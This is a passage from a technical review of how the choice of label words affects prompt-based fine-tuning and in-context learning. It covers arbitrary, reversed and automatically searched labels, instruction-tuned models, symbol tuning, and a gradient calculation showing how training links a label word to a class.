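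However, how much benefit bad label words can remove depends on the model. On SNLI, with 16 examples per class, an ordinary prompt outperformed the head by 28.8 points with RoBERTa-large but by only 7.8 with BERT-large, an older masked model.

The other two explanations are harder to separate, because film reviews are both easy to learn and familiar to the pretrained model. One way to measure how easy a task is to learn is the accuracy of a head trained on a few examples, since a head gets no hint about what the classes mean. A rough measure of what the pretrained model already separates is the accuracy of the prompt, with its ordinary label words, before any fine-tuning. Gao, Fisch and Chen report both for RoBERTa-large:

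| Task | Always the commonest class | Prompt, no training | Head, 16 per class | Prompt, 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9% | 83.6% | 81.4% | 92.7% |
| SNLI | 33.8% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 77.2% |
| RTE | 52.7% | 51.3% | 54.4% | 69.1% |
| Subj | 50.0% | 51.4% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

SST-2 scores well on both measures and RTE on neither, so these two tasks can't show which property matters. Subj, the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, could show this, because the prompt is at chance before training but a head reaches 90.8 percent after learning from 32 examples. If arbitrary words work when a task is easy to learn, "cat" and "dog" should do about as well on Subj as "subjective" and "objective". If they work only when the pretrained model already gets the answers right, they should do badly. None of these groups ran that test. The head's result suggests that "cat"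 and "dog" would do well, because a head learns the task from random class vectors.

The results on Yahoo count against the idea that initial accuracy is enough. In separate experiments, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel found that RoBERTa-large scored 47.7 percent on Yahoo before any training, averaged over 14 patterns, compared with about 10 percent for guessing among ten classes. Yet random words lowered accuracy more on Yahoo than on any other task that Schick and colleagues tried. A likely reason is that 50 examples spread over ten classes leave only five for learning what each class's words stand for. This can't be the full explanation, since accuracy on MNLI still fell by 14.7 points with about 17 examples per class.

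Difficulty doesn't explain everything either. In Webson and Pavlick's preliminary runs, the score with "0" and "1" as label words rose from 56.7 to 69.5 percent when the pattern changed from "It is \_\_\_ to be true that" to "It \_\_\_ be true that", with the same task, model and number of examples. Changing the text around the blank also changed the hidden state from which the model scores the label words. With some patterns but not others, that hidden state may already differ between entailed and unentailed pairs in a way that a few examples can connect to any two words. The preliminary runs fit this explanation but are too few to establish it.

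Accuracy before training may not reflect a difference of this kind. Suppose that the score of "Yes" exceeds the score of "No" by 3 on entailed pairs and by 1 on all the others. The model then answers "Yes" every time, and its accuracy on RTE is close to chance. But training only has to lower "Yes" by 2 relative to "No" for the model to classify every pair correctly. This could be why "Yes" and "No" start at 51.3 percent on RTE and reach 69.1 after 32 examples. Checking this would require the scores themselves.

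So the available results make it unlikely that the label words or the model are the main cause of the contrast between reviews and entailment. They don't show how much of the contrast comes from task difficulty and how much from what the hidden state at the blank already contains.

### Reversed words can be worse than arbitrary ones

On SST-2, using "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative gave 83.2 percent accuracy after training, compared with 91.5 and 86.2 percent for the two orders of "cat" and "dog". The reversed pair did worse because it started further behind. Before training, "great" and "terrible" in the correct order classify 83.6 percent of the reviews correctly, so the reversed order classifies only 16.4 percent correctly. A pair unrelated to sentiment would start near 50 percent. Training on 32 examples raised the reversed pair's accuracy by 67 points, to about the level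 the correct order reaches without training.

The evidence from SST-2 alone is moderate. The reversed pair's results varied a lot between draws, so its 3-point deficit against "dog" and "cat" could easily be due to chance, though its 8.3-point deficit against "cat" and "dog" is less likely to be.

Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel found the same ordering in a different setting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on short descriptions of each class instead of labelled examples. A news topic such as business had six texts, including the word "finance", a dictionary definition and the first sentence of a Wikipedia article. On topic and sentiment tasks, newly added tokens with random vectors did better than real label words deliberately matched to the wrong classes. With either kind of label, the fine-tuned model was only slightly less accurate than with the correct words, and far more accurate than RoBERTa using the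 correct words without fine-tuning.

Reversing some label pairs lowers performance much more than reversing others. In the first version of Webson and Pavlick's paper, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered performance by 18.8 points with the best instructive pattern. Swapping "must" and "might" lowered it by 10.3 points, and swapping "likely" and "unlikely" lowered it by only 2.9. The reversed "likely" and "unlikely" pair scored 67.0 percent, higher than every arbitrary pair they tried in the same pattern.

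A possible reason is that "likely" and "unlikely" appear in very similar sentences, so a model trained to fill blanks may barely distinguish them. Webson and Pavlick cite an earlier finding that BERT, given a sentence about a rotten apple, assigned a higher probability to describing the apple as "edible" than as "inedible". If the model only weakly links each word to its proper class, training has little to undo when a researcher reverses the pair.

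On SNLI, the prompt kept much of its benefit even with the wrong label words. The rotated words, each assigned to the wrong class, reached 60.6 percent, 12 points above the head's 48.4. The hidden state at the blank evidently helped distinguish the three classes even when none of the words suited its class.

### Words with the same meaning can differ greatly

The effect of a label word depends on more than its meaning. On RTE with 30 examples, replacing "yes" and "no" with the near-synonyms "true" and "false" lowered the score by 11 points, more than two thirds of the drop caused by using arbitrary words. On SST-2, however, "good" and "bad" scored within 0.2 points of "great" and "terrible".

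The same near-synonyms can also do well or badly depending on the pattern, even though their meaning stays the same. "Positive" and "negative" scored 62.8 percent after "Is it guaranteed true that" and the hypothesis, but 71.7 percent in "It is \_\_\_ to be true that". In ordinary text, "yes" and "no" often follow a question, while "positive" and "negative" seldom do. The pretrained model was therefore trained more on predicting whether "yes" or "no" comes next, which may explain that pair's early advantage after a question.

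Even capitalising a label word can change the model's prediction. Webson and Pavlick found that GPT-3 often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but "No" a higher probability than "Yes", on the same example. A difference in meaning can't explain this. The capitalised and uncapitalised forms are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, and each has its own occurrences in the pretraining text.

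Automatic searches for label words give the clearest evidence that a word can work well without an obvious meaning. Gao, Fisch and Chen listed, for each class, the 100 words to which RoBERTa gave the highest probability at the blank on that class's training examples, before any fine-tuning. From these lists they kept the 100 combinations that best classified the training examples, still without fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model with each combination and picked the one that did best on held-out examples, without checking at any step what the words meant.

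For SNLI, the search ranked "Alright", "Watch" and "Except" first for entailment, neutral and contradiction, followed by "Hi", "Watch" and "Worse". The label words it found reached 75.6 percent on SNLI, against 77.2 for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". They beat the hand-picked words by about two points on TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, and by almost three on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases. Webson and Pavlick suggest that words like "Except" do well because they match the way related sentences follow each other in the pretraining text.

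Schick and colleagues used a different search and also found both sensible and odd words. Their ten words for entailment on MNLI included "Yes", "Yeah" and "Sure", but also "Register", "Computer" and "Alan". For the neutral class they included "she", "god" and "Georgia". With 50 labelled examples, this method reached 62.4 percent on MNLI, compared with 63.9 for hand-picked words and 49.2 for random ones. Most of the words in these lists look as unrelated to entailment as random words, but the search selected them because their scores at the blank differed between the classes in the training examples.

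On Subj, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, label words that seem to fit their class poorly did better than sensible ones. *PROMPTDA* (Chen and Shu, 2022) trained RoBERTa-large on eight examples per class, with three label words for each class. Hand-picked words, such as "neutral" for objective sentences and "emotional" for subjective ones, gave 82.4 percent accuracy. Words from an automatic search, which included "disturbing" and "terrifying" for objective sentences and "nonsense" for subjective ones, gave 86.8 percent. The lead is uncertain because accuracy with the hand-picked words had a standard deviation of almost ten points over five draws.

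The odd choices may make sense for this dataset. Its subjective sentences come from reviews, and its objective sentences come from film plot summaries, which often describe disturbing events. "Disturbing" may therefore be a likely word to fill the blank after a plot summary, even though it is a poor name for the class "objective".

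## The same test on larger, instruction-tuned models

RoBERTa-large and ALBERT have fewer than 400 million parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. Most models in use today are larger and instruction-tuned, meaning that after pretraining, their developers trained them further on instructions paired with good responses. Such a model might depend more on the meaning of labels because it was trained to answer in ordinary words, or less because a prompt can define what "A" and "B" stand for.

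Two studies from 2025 and 2026 fine-tuned larger, instruction-tuned models with several sets of labels. The choice of labels could change a model's score by more than 40 points before fine-tuning, but changed it by less than two points afterward. In both studies, however, the prompt defined the labels, so neither exactly repeats Le Scao and Rush's test with first names.

### Six mappings for entailment

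Berdichevsky and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on RTE with six label mappings and defined each one in the prompt. One prompt lists "Y" for entailment and "N" for not entailment, and another swaps the two letters.

Berdichevsky and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows, so it contains far fewer adjustable numbers than the matrix it corrects. Together, the corrections amount to about 0.15 percent of the model's weights. For each mapping, they trained five times on RTE's roughly 2,400 examples, with the examples in a different order each time.

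| Entailment / not entailment | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 90.6% | 95.1 ± 0.4% |
| 1 / 0 | 89.1% | 94.4 ± 0.2% |
| A / B | 91.3% | 94.5 ± 0.3% |
| B / A | 90.2% | 94.2 ± 0.3% |
| Y / N | 85.5% | 95.4 ± 0.7% |
| N / Y | 44.7% | 94.0 ± 0.2% |

Before training, reversing "Y" and "N" lowered accuracy by 41 points, while reversing the digits or the letters "A" and "B" lowered it by less than two points. The prompt defined all six mappings, so the larger drop probably occurred because "Y" and "N" already suggest yes and no.

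If the model had ignored the reversed definitions and kept using "Y" for entailment, it would have been wrong wherever it was previously right and scored about 14.5 percent, well below the actual 44.7. If it had followed them as well as it followed the normal ones, it would have scored about 85.5 percent. It may have followed the reversed definitions on some pairs and the usual meanings on others, or it may have given nearly the same answer every time, which would score close to 50 percent on RTE. The accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

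Training raised accuracy with the reversed mapping, "N"/"Y", by 49 points, to within 1.4 points of the normal one, a gap of about four of RTE's 277 evaluation texts. The gap is larger than variation between training runs would explain, but every run was evaluated on the same texts, and an accuracy near 95 percent on so few texts has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The mappings "1"/"0" and "B"/"A" also finished slightly below their counterparts, by 0.7 and 0.3 points, even though they reverse only a customary order. The remaining gap for "N"/"Y" may therefore have little to do with meaning.

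The results before training also show that a large instruction-tuned model can use label definitions in the prompt. Llama reached 91.3 percent without any training when the prompt defined "A" and "B". In Webson and Pavlick's test, the prompt defined "cat" and "dog", but ALBERT was still at chance after 30 training examples. Once defined, "A" and "B" stand for meaningful words, like the options in a multiple-choice exam. RoBERTa was given no such definitions with the null verbalizer.

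To repeat Le Scao and Rush's experiment more closely, Berdichevsky and colleagues would have had to delete the definitions from the prompt and train Llama on the bare letters or on first names. However, their "N"/"Y" mapping is in one respect a harsher test than first names, because it reverses the usual meanings.

The experiments also used only one amount of training data, so there is no learning curve. On RTE, RoBERTa needed about 404 more examples when the label words were random names. With 2,400 examples, a delay of that size would have little effect on accuracy, so the near-equal scores fit the earlier finding that label words mainly affect the speed of learning. The scores don't show how well Llama would do with the reversed mapping after 32 examples. Accuracy usually peaked after two or three passes through the training data, which for RTE is only about 100 to 150 updates of 50 examples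 each.

### Forty-seven labels for clinical messages

A two-class task like RTE requires the model to learn only two links between labels and classes. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) tests a task with 47 labels. The model reads a message between a patient and a clinician and labels what each part is doing with one of nine codes and one of 38 sub-codes, quoting the words that support the choice. The paper is mainly about a training method for uneven data, but an appendix compares four ways of writing the labels.

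| Type of label | Examples |
|---|---|
| Descriptive names | PartnershipProvider, salutation, Diagnostics |
| Bracketed codes | C0 or S00, inside angle brackets |
| Numbers | 0, 00, 08 |
| Short aliases | Partner, Hello, Test |

Fodeh and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the model finds:

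> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.4 on sub-codes with descriptive names, 0 with bracketed codes, 35.8 with numbers and 32.1 with short aliases. Fodeh and colleagues conclude that meaning matters most when a model has had no training on the task. Their scores only partly support this. The model scored just 2.6 points lower with numbers, which mean nothing, than with descriptive names, but 6.3 points lower with aliases, which were supposed to keep some of the meaning.

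Meaning also can't explain the zero for bracketed codes, since "S00" in brackets is no more arbitrary than "00". Fodeh and colleagues suggest that text in angle brackets resembles the control markers that separate parts of a model's input, which models learn not to write in ordinary answers. The model can fail this way because it has to write out its whole answer and can write anything. This can't happen with Berdichevsky and colleagues' method, which compares only the permitted labels. The appendix is also inconsistent about the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B. It reports nearly complete failure with bracketed codes at every size, but elsewhere gives the 14B model sub-code scores between 45.7 and 49.2 for all four types of label.

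The training set contained 448 messages. After fine-tuning, the scores on sub-codes were almost the same for every type of label:

| Model | Descriptive names | Bracketed codes | Numbers | Short aliases | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.9 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.2 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 1.3 |

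With bracketed codes, the 8B model's score rose from 0 to 66.9, slightly above its score with descriptive names. Fodeh and colleagues say that training reduces the differences between label types to one or two points, which matches the results in the table.

Only the smallest model did best with descriptive names. It did so again in two further versions of the training that gave the label tokens extra weight in the loss, but descriptive names never led the next-best type by more than 0.6 points. In one of those versions, the 3B model scored 1.7 points lower with descriptive names than with bracketed codes. The paper gives one figure for each combination, with no error bars, so gaps of this size may be due to chance. Descriptive names may give very small models a slight lasting benefit, but the evidence is weak.

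The effect on rare labels could still be larger than these averages show. The F1 score pools all the annotations, and a few sub-codes account for many of them. The dataset has 333 annotations for "salutation" and 296 for "signoff", but only six for "PositiveRemarks" and two for "EncourageQuestions". A descriptive name should help most where the model has seen the fewest examples, but those sub-codes barely affect the pooled score. Separate scores for rare and common sub-codes would show whether it does, but the appendix does not compare the four types of label this way.

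### A larger gap on patents

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) found bigger differences after fine-tuning. Mistral 7B, trained with LoRA to sort patents into five classes, reached an F1 score of 75.3 when it answered with letters, 78.5 with full class names and 85.0 with a JSON list.

Names beat letters by 3.2 points, a larger gap than any that remained on RTE or the clinical messages. If the gap is real, class names can still help after training, even when the prompt defines each letter. But switching from plain names to a JSON list raised the score by twice as much, so the answer format mattered more than whether the labels were words or letters.

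Each of these scores also comes from a single run. In the paper's main comparison of two models on the same patents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to +5 points. With a test set of that size, a difference of 3.2 points could easily arise by chance. The three formats differed much more on a second dataset, where one patent can belong to several of 14 categories, but there the model also has to produce a list of varying length. This is evidence that the form of the answer can matter after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about whether its meaning matters.

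### When the weights stay fixed

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares fine-tuning with in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged, on the same reversed labels. The task is to decide whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. The correct answer is "No" if they do and "Yes" if they don't. A model that only read examples in its prompt did very badly. Fine-tuned models did much better, especially those whose training inputs also contained labelled examples.

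Many other studies reverse the labels in the prompt but keep the original labels for scoring. A model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would then score 0 percent on a two-class task, and one that ignored them would keep its usual accuracy. A lower score therefore means that the examples had more influence. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, scored eight models in this way, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks. These are the results for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2, the film-review task:

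| Examples in the prompt | Instruct, correct labels | Instruct, reversed labels | Base, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 86.6% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 92.5% | 47.4% | 37.4% |

With eight reversed examples, the base model, which has had no instruction tuning, followed the reversal in about 63 percent of its answers. The instruction-tuned model did so in about 53 percent.

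The claim in the paper's subtitle that small models "cannot flip their labels" is based mainly on a measure called the semantic override rate, which was exactly zero in every experiment. This measure counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, which is impossible because the two labels always differ. The rate would be zero even for a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

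The accuracy figures support a more modest conclusion, that eight examples were too few for a consistent reversal. Their influence was still growing rapidly between four and eight examples, and it varied a lot between models. Gemma 3 4B still scored 81.6 percent after eight reversed examples, so fewer than a fifth of its answers followed them. The prompt asks the model to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG" but then gives examples that use those labels backwards, so a model that follows the written request may still be learning from the examples.

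Normal labels can lose their advantage when the prompt contains more examples. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, gave Mistral 7B search results and posts from Twitter, some of which advertised illegal goods or services. They compared the normal labels "benign" and "illicit" with the same two labels swapped and with abstract labels such as "A" and "B". The normal labels did best with fewer than 16 examples, but with 32 or more, the swapped and abstract labels did as well and sometimes slightly better. This pattern resembles the learning curves for fine-tuning with random names.

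On a second task, with 12 kinds of illegal promotion and one benign class, names such as "gambling" performed much better than abstract labels at every number of examples tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that names give the model a familiar concept for each class, whereas with abstract labels it must learn 13 unfamiliar links between labels and classes from the prompt alone. Even a prompt with 64 examples has only about five per class, so abstract labels might catch up if the prompt contained more.

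Two other studies suggest that models adapt to reversed labels in context slowly and often incompletely. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model came to follow reversed labels for the sentiment of financial news, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested the older LLaMA and Falcon models with 100 random draws of examples. The models usually performed significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even in the longest prompts tested.

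The usual meaning of a label tends to persist longer during in-context learning than during fine-tuning. On RTE, fine-tuning removed nearly all of a 41-point deficit because it could change the weights that link "Y" with yes, whereas in-context learning has to overcome that link without changing the weights.

### Model size and instruction tuning

The idea that only large models can follow reversed labels comes from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), which tested several families of models with 16 examples per class. When all the labels in the prompt were reversed, accuracy on the original labels fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. Smaller models barely changed their answers. Even the largest version of GPT-3 fell only to about chance, so it no longer followed the usual meanings but didn't follow the reversed ones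 either.

The same paper tested arbitrary labels, for example by replacing "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. RTE was again difficult. With eight examples per class, Google's PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and clearly above chance only at 540 billion. Even small models did better than chance on film reviews. Fine-tuning with "cat" and "dog" had shown the same contrast between the two tasks.

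Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to follow reversed ones. With arbitrary labels, the 8-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned model, scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM of the same size. When the prompt reversed every label, PaLM's accuracy on the original labels fell as low as 31 percent, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. This may be because instruction tuning uses natural labels throughout, so the model practices both learning from examples and treating "positive" as positive. On film reviews, the base Llama model also followed reversed labels more often than the instruction-tuned one.

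These experiments are several years old, and their size thresholds don't fully apply to newer models. The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 scored well below 50 percent on film reviews with only eight reversed examples.

### Training a model to learn new labels from its prompt

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) used arbitrary labels to make models better at in-context learning. For each training prompt, they chose one of 22 datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols drawn at random from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. The prompt contained two to ten labelled examples per class, followed by a new text. They fine-tuned the model to produce the right symbol for that text.

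Since "foo" might stand for a favourable review in one prompt and a question about geography in another, the model can't lower its training loss by storing a link between "foo" and any class in its weights. It has to work out the link from the examples in each prompt. By contrast, Le Scao and Rush's label "Laura" means yes in every training example, so the model can store that link in its weights and needs no labelled examples in its prompt afterwards.

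Wei and colleagues applied symbol tuning to Flan-PaLM and tested it on 11 new tasks, with four examples per class and symbols that had not appeared in training. Guessing would score 42.4 percent on average. Each cell gives accuracy before and after symbol tuning:

| Model | Natural labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
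| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

When the prompt contained instructions, using arbitrary labels instead of natural ones lowered accuracy by 17.3 points for the 62B model and 11.5 for the 540B model before symbol tuning. After symbol tuning, it lowered accuracy by about four points for each. The difference disappeared for the 8B model, but partly because its accuracy with natural labels fell by 6.3 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that symbol tuning may have overridden some of the small model's prior knowledge. A model that has learned to ignore what labels usually mean can lose accuracy when those meanings would help.

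*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a related method for a model that takes speech as well as text. The method keeps the familiar labels but shuffles their definitions for each small batch of training examples. In one batch, the prompt defines "neutral" as any hint of approval or happiness, and in another as any hint of criticism or sadness. This is meant to teach the model to follow whatever definition the prompt gives. Llama often failed to do this on RTE before training, when the prompt defined "N" as entailment.

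Symbol tuning also helped with reversed labels, although Wei and colleagues included none in the training. They reversed the labels in both the examples and the scoring, so a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score 100 percent. Flan-PaLM had scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised its average by 26.5 points for the 8B model, 33.7 for the 62B and 34.0 for the 540B. On some datasets, including Subj, the tuned models followed the reversed labels much better than chance, but their average over all the datasets was still not significantly better than guessing.

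## How training attaches an arbitrary word to a class

Fine-tuning can link "Laura" to yes by changing the label-word vector, which the model uses to compute the score of "Laura". It can also change the layers below, so that the hidden state at the blank better fits the existing vector on texts whose answer is yes. The same loss drives both changes. A short calculation gives their direction and size for any pair of label words, and that calculation has no term for what the words mean.

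### The calculation for two classes

Call the classes a and b, their label-word vectors w_a and w_b, and the hidden state at the blank h. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores:

> z = w_a · h − w_b · h = (w_a − w_b) · h
>
> p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a text of class a, the loss is −log p(a), which equals log(1 + e^(−z)). Its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p(a)). Raising z therefore always lowers the loss, and lowers it fastest when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The chain rule then gives the gradients, which list how the loss responds to a small change in each number:

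> gradient for h: −(1 − p(a)) × (w_a − w_b)
>
> gradient for w_a: −(1 − p(a)) × h
>
> gradient for w_b: (1 − p(a)) × h

If training could change h directly, a gradient descent step of size η on a text of class a would add η(1 − p(a)) × (w_a − w_b) to h and raise z by η(1 − p(a)) × |w_a − w_b|². The squared length is positive unless the two vectors are identical, so z rises whether the label words are "Laura" and "Kevin" or "yes" and "no". For a text of class b, the step points the other way, with p(a) in place of 1 − p(a).

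In practice, the model computes h from each text, so training can change h only by changing the weights of the layers that produce it. Let J be the table of how much each number in h changes when each weight changes slightly. One small step then raises z by η(1 − p(a)) × |Jᵀ(w_a − w_b)|², where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. This is again a squared length, so a small enough step can't lower z on the text that produced the step. It can still lower z on other texts, an effect that the kernel theory of fine-tuning describes.

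The other two gradients move w_a toward the hidden states of class a texts and w_b away from them. Suppose both words start equally likely on every text and the hidden states stay fixed. One pass through equal numbers of texts from each class then changes w_a − w_b in proportion to the average hidden state for class a minus the average for class b.

### Three starting points

The meaning of the words does affect where training starts. Take one text of class a, with invented scores for three pairs of label words:

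| Label words | z | p(a) | Loss | Strength of the push, 1 − p(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Arbitrary | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Training pushes z up about seven times as strongly with reversed words as with informative words, because the model is confidently wrong. But z also has further to rise with reversed words. It must rise by 4 to reach the score at which informative words start, compared with 2 for arbitrary words.

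The large early updates cover much of that extra distance quickly. If the step size and the length of w_a − w_b are such that each update raises z by exactly 1 − p(a), the reversed pair moves from −2 to −1.12, then to −0.37, then to 0.22, so the model classifies the text correctly after three updates. Passing 2 takes eight more, because the updates shrink as p(a) rises. The arbitrary pair, starting from 0, takes eight updates to pass 2, only three fewer than the reversed pair.

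A real arbitrary pair would rarely start with z at 0 on every text. A pretrained model might assign "cat" a higher probability than "dog" on every text, with z at about 1.5. Texts of the "dog" class would then push z down with a strength of 0.82, while texts of the "cat" class would push it up with a strength of 0.18. The first updates would mostly remove the general bias toward "cat", and only later updates would separate the classes.

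Fine-tuning usually runs for hundreds or thousands of updates, so a few extra ones would hardly matter. But in Le Scao and Rush's experiments, models needed up to about 400 extra examples when the label words were random names. The calculation for a single text can't explain the extra examples, because it leaves out what the model does with texts it has never seen.

### Why more examples help when more training steps may not

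Several rules usually fit a small training set. When one sentence entails another, the two often share many words, so a model trained on a few pairs might learn to recognise entailment or only shared words. The Iraq example separates the two rules because its premise contains nearly every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it.

Suppose that the hidden state at the blank already carries both features. Let E be +1 for an entailed pair and −1 otherwise, and let S be +1 for a pair with many shared words and −1 otherwise. The score difference in favour of the entailment word is:

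> z = u × E + v × S

Informative label words start with u = 2 and v = 0, because pretraining has tied "yes" and "no" to something like entailment. Arbitrary words start with u = 0 and v = 0, and reversed words with u = −2 and v = 0. Now suppose that E and S agree on every training pair. The gradients for u and v are then identical, so training raises both by the same amount. If it continues until z is 4 on entailed pairs and −4 on the others, the results are:

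| Label words | u and v before | u and v after | Training pairs | Iraq pair (E = −1, S = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2 and 0 | 3 and 1 | all correct | z = −2, correct |
| Arbitrary | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | all correct | z = 0, undecided |
| Reversed | −2 and 0 | 1 and 3 | all correct | z = 2, wrong |

All three models fit the training data equally well, and each treats the Iraq pair exactly as it did before training. Another thousand updates on the same pairs would raise u and v together and leave their difference unchanged. Adding a training pair like the Iraq one would raise u and lower v, and so begin to favour the right rule whatever the label words.

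The more irrelevant features the texts have, the more examples training needs to rule them all out. A feature present in half of the texts in each class matches the labels of four examples by chance one time in 16, and those of 32 examples one time in four billion. Features that correlate partly with the class are harder to exclude. A feature that agrees with the label 80 percent of the time has a 41 percent chance of matching all four examples, and about a one in 1,300 chance of matching all 32. Combinations of features can also fit a dataset that no single feature fits, so more than one rule may fit even thousands of examples.

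This account predicts the order found on film reviews, where informative words did best and reversed ones worst. It is still an inference, because the experiments with names and nouns measured accuracy and did not identify the features the models used. A more direct test would train one model with "yes" and "no" and another with "cat" and "dog" on the same few sentence pairs, then compare them on new pairs where entailment and word overlap point to different labels.

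Measurements with ordinary label words support the part about examples and steps. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large, on 13 tasks. On MNLI, accuracy was 67.5 percent with 64 examples per class and 81.8 percent with 4,096. The smaller run repeated each example 32 to 128 times, depending on the number of examples per update, while the larger run repeated each only 4 to 16 times. The extra repetition did not make up for the missing examples. However, the larger run also had eight times as many updates, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of examples.

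In the larger runs, the model classified all its training texts correctly. On MNLI, it had 12,288 training texts and still misclassified about 18 percent of new ones. Once a model fits its training texts confidently, 1 − p for the correct class is close to zero on each one, so further updates on the same texts change the model very little.

### Label words with no pretraining behind them

The newly added random tokens and the mismatched words that Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel tested show how much the starting vectors matter. The training texts were short class descriptions, between 24 and 125 per task. These are the results for RoBERTa-large on five of their nine datasets, with averages over all nine:

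| Task | Correct words, no training | Correct words | Random tokens | Mismatched words | Model with a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (4 topics) | 68.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% | 66.4% | 77.8% |
| Yahoo (10 topics) | 47.7% | 60.8% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 50.9% |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of article) | 63.9% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 78.2% |
| Yelp (5 ratings) | 38.7% | 51.3% | 46.4% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 63.7% | 91.3% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 86.6% |
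| Average of nine | 58.8% | 77.7% | 73.4% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

Random tokens lowered scores by 4.3 points on average and kept about three quarters of the gain from training, so word knowledge in the label vectors was helpful but not necessary. Mismatched words lowered scores by 12.3 points, and on AG's News and Yahoo the model did slightly worse after training with them than it had with the correct words before any training. Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel describe the losses as slight, which fits the random tokens better than the mismatched words.

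The random tokens had no meaning at first, but the training texts, such as the word "finance" for business, pointed directly to their classes. A model that already represents "finance" and a report on company profits in similar ways can connect both to the same token after very few examples. Ordinary training texts are less direct, so random tokens might need more of them to perform as well.

With RoBERTa-base, the averages were 72.2 percent for correct words, 65.9 for random tokens and 64.8 for mismatched words. Mismatched words were therefore only 1.1 points worse than random tokens in this smaller model, compared with eight points worse in the larger one. The larger model may associate words more strongly with their usual meanings, but the training settings also differed and could explain some of the difference.

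Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel chose those settings on a separate collection of newsgroup posts, trying five learning rates, which control the size of each update. For correct words, the best rate was 0.0000005 with both models. For random and mismatched words, it was 10 times larger with RoBERTa-large and 100 times larger with RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa-large also trained for 3,240 updates with random words and 3,000 with mismatched words, compared with 1,920 for correct words. The calculation predicts these differences if correct words start close to a good solution and the others start further away. The gap in learning rates for RoBERTa-base may be more than 100-fold, since its two best rates were the lowest and highest of the five tested.

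Accuracy also depended more on the pattern when the label words were random or mismatched. Across 14 patterns and three random starts, the standard deviation averaged 2.3 points for correct words and about 6 for both random tokens and mismatched words. On DBPedia it was 13 points for random tokens, so some runs fell well below the 85.4 percent average. Informative words may steer training toward the right features, so that results vary more without them, but the higher learning rate could also make training less stable.

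### Learning the label vectors from data

Since the model uses only the label words' vectors, a researcher can drop the words and let training find a vector for each class. WARP, a method from 2021, does this with a set of trainable class vectors called a soft verbalizer. The vectors are trained by gradient descent, like the weights of a classification head, but WARP scores each class by comparing its vector with the hidden state at the blank.

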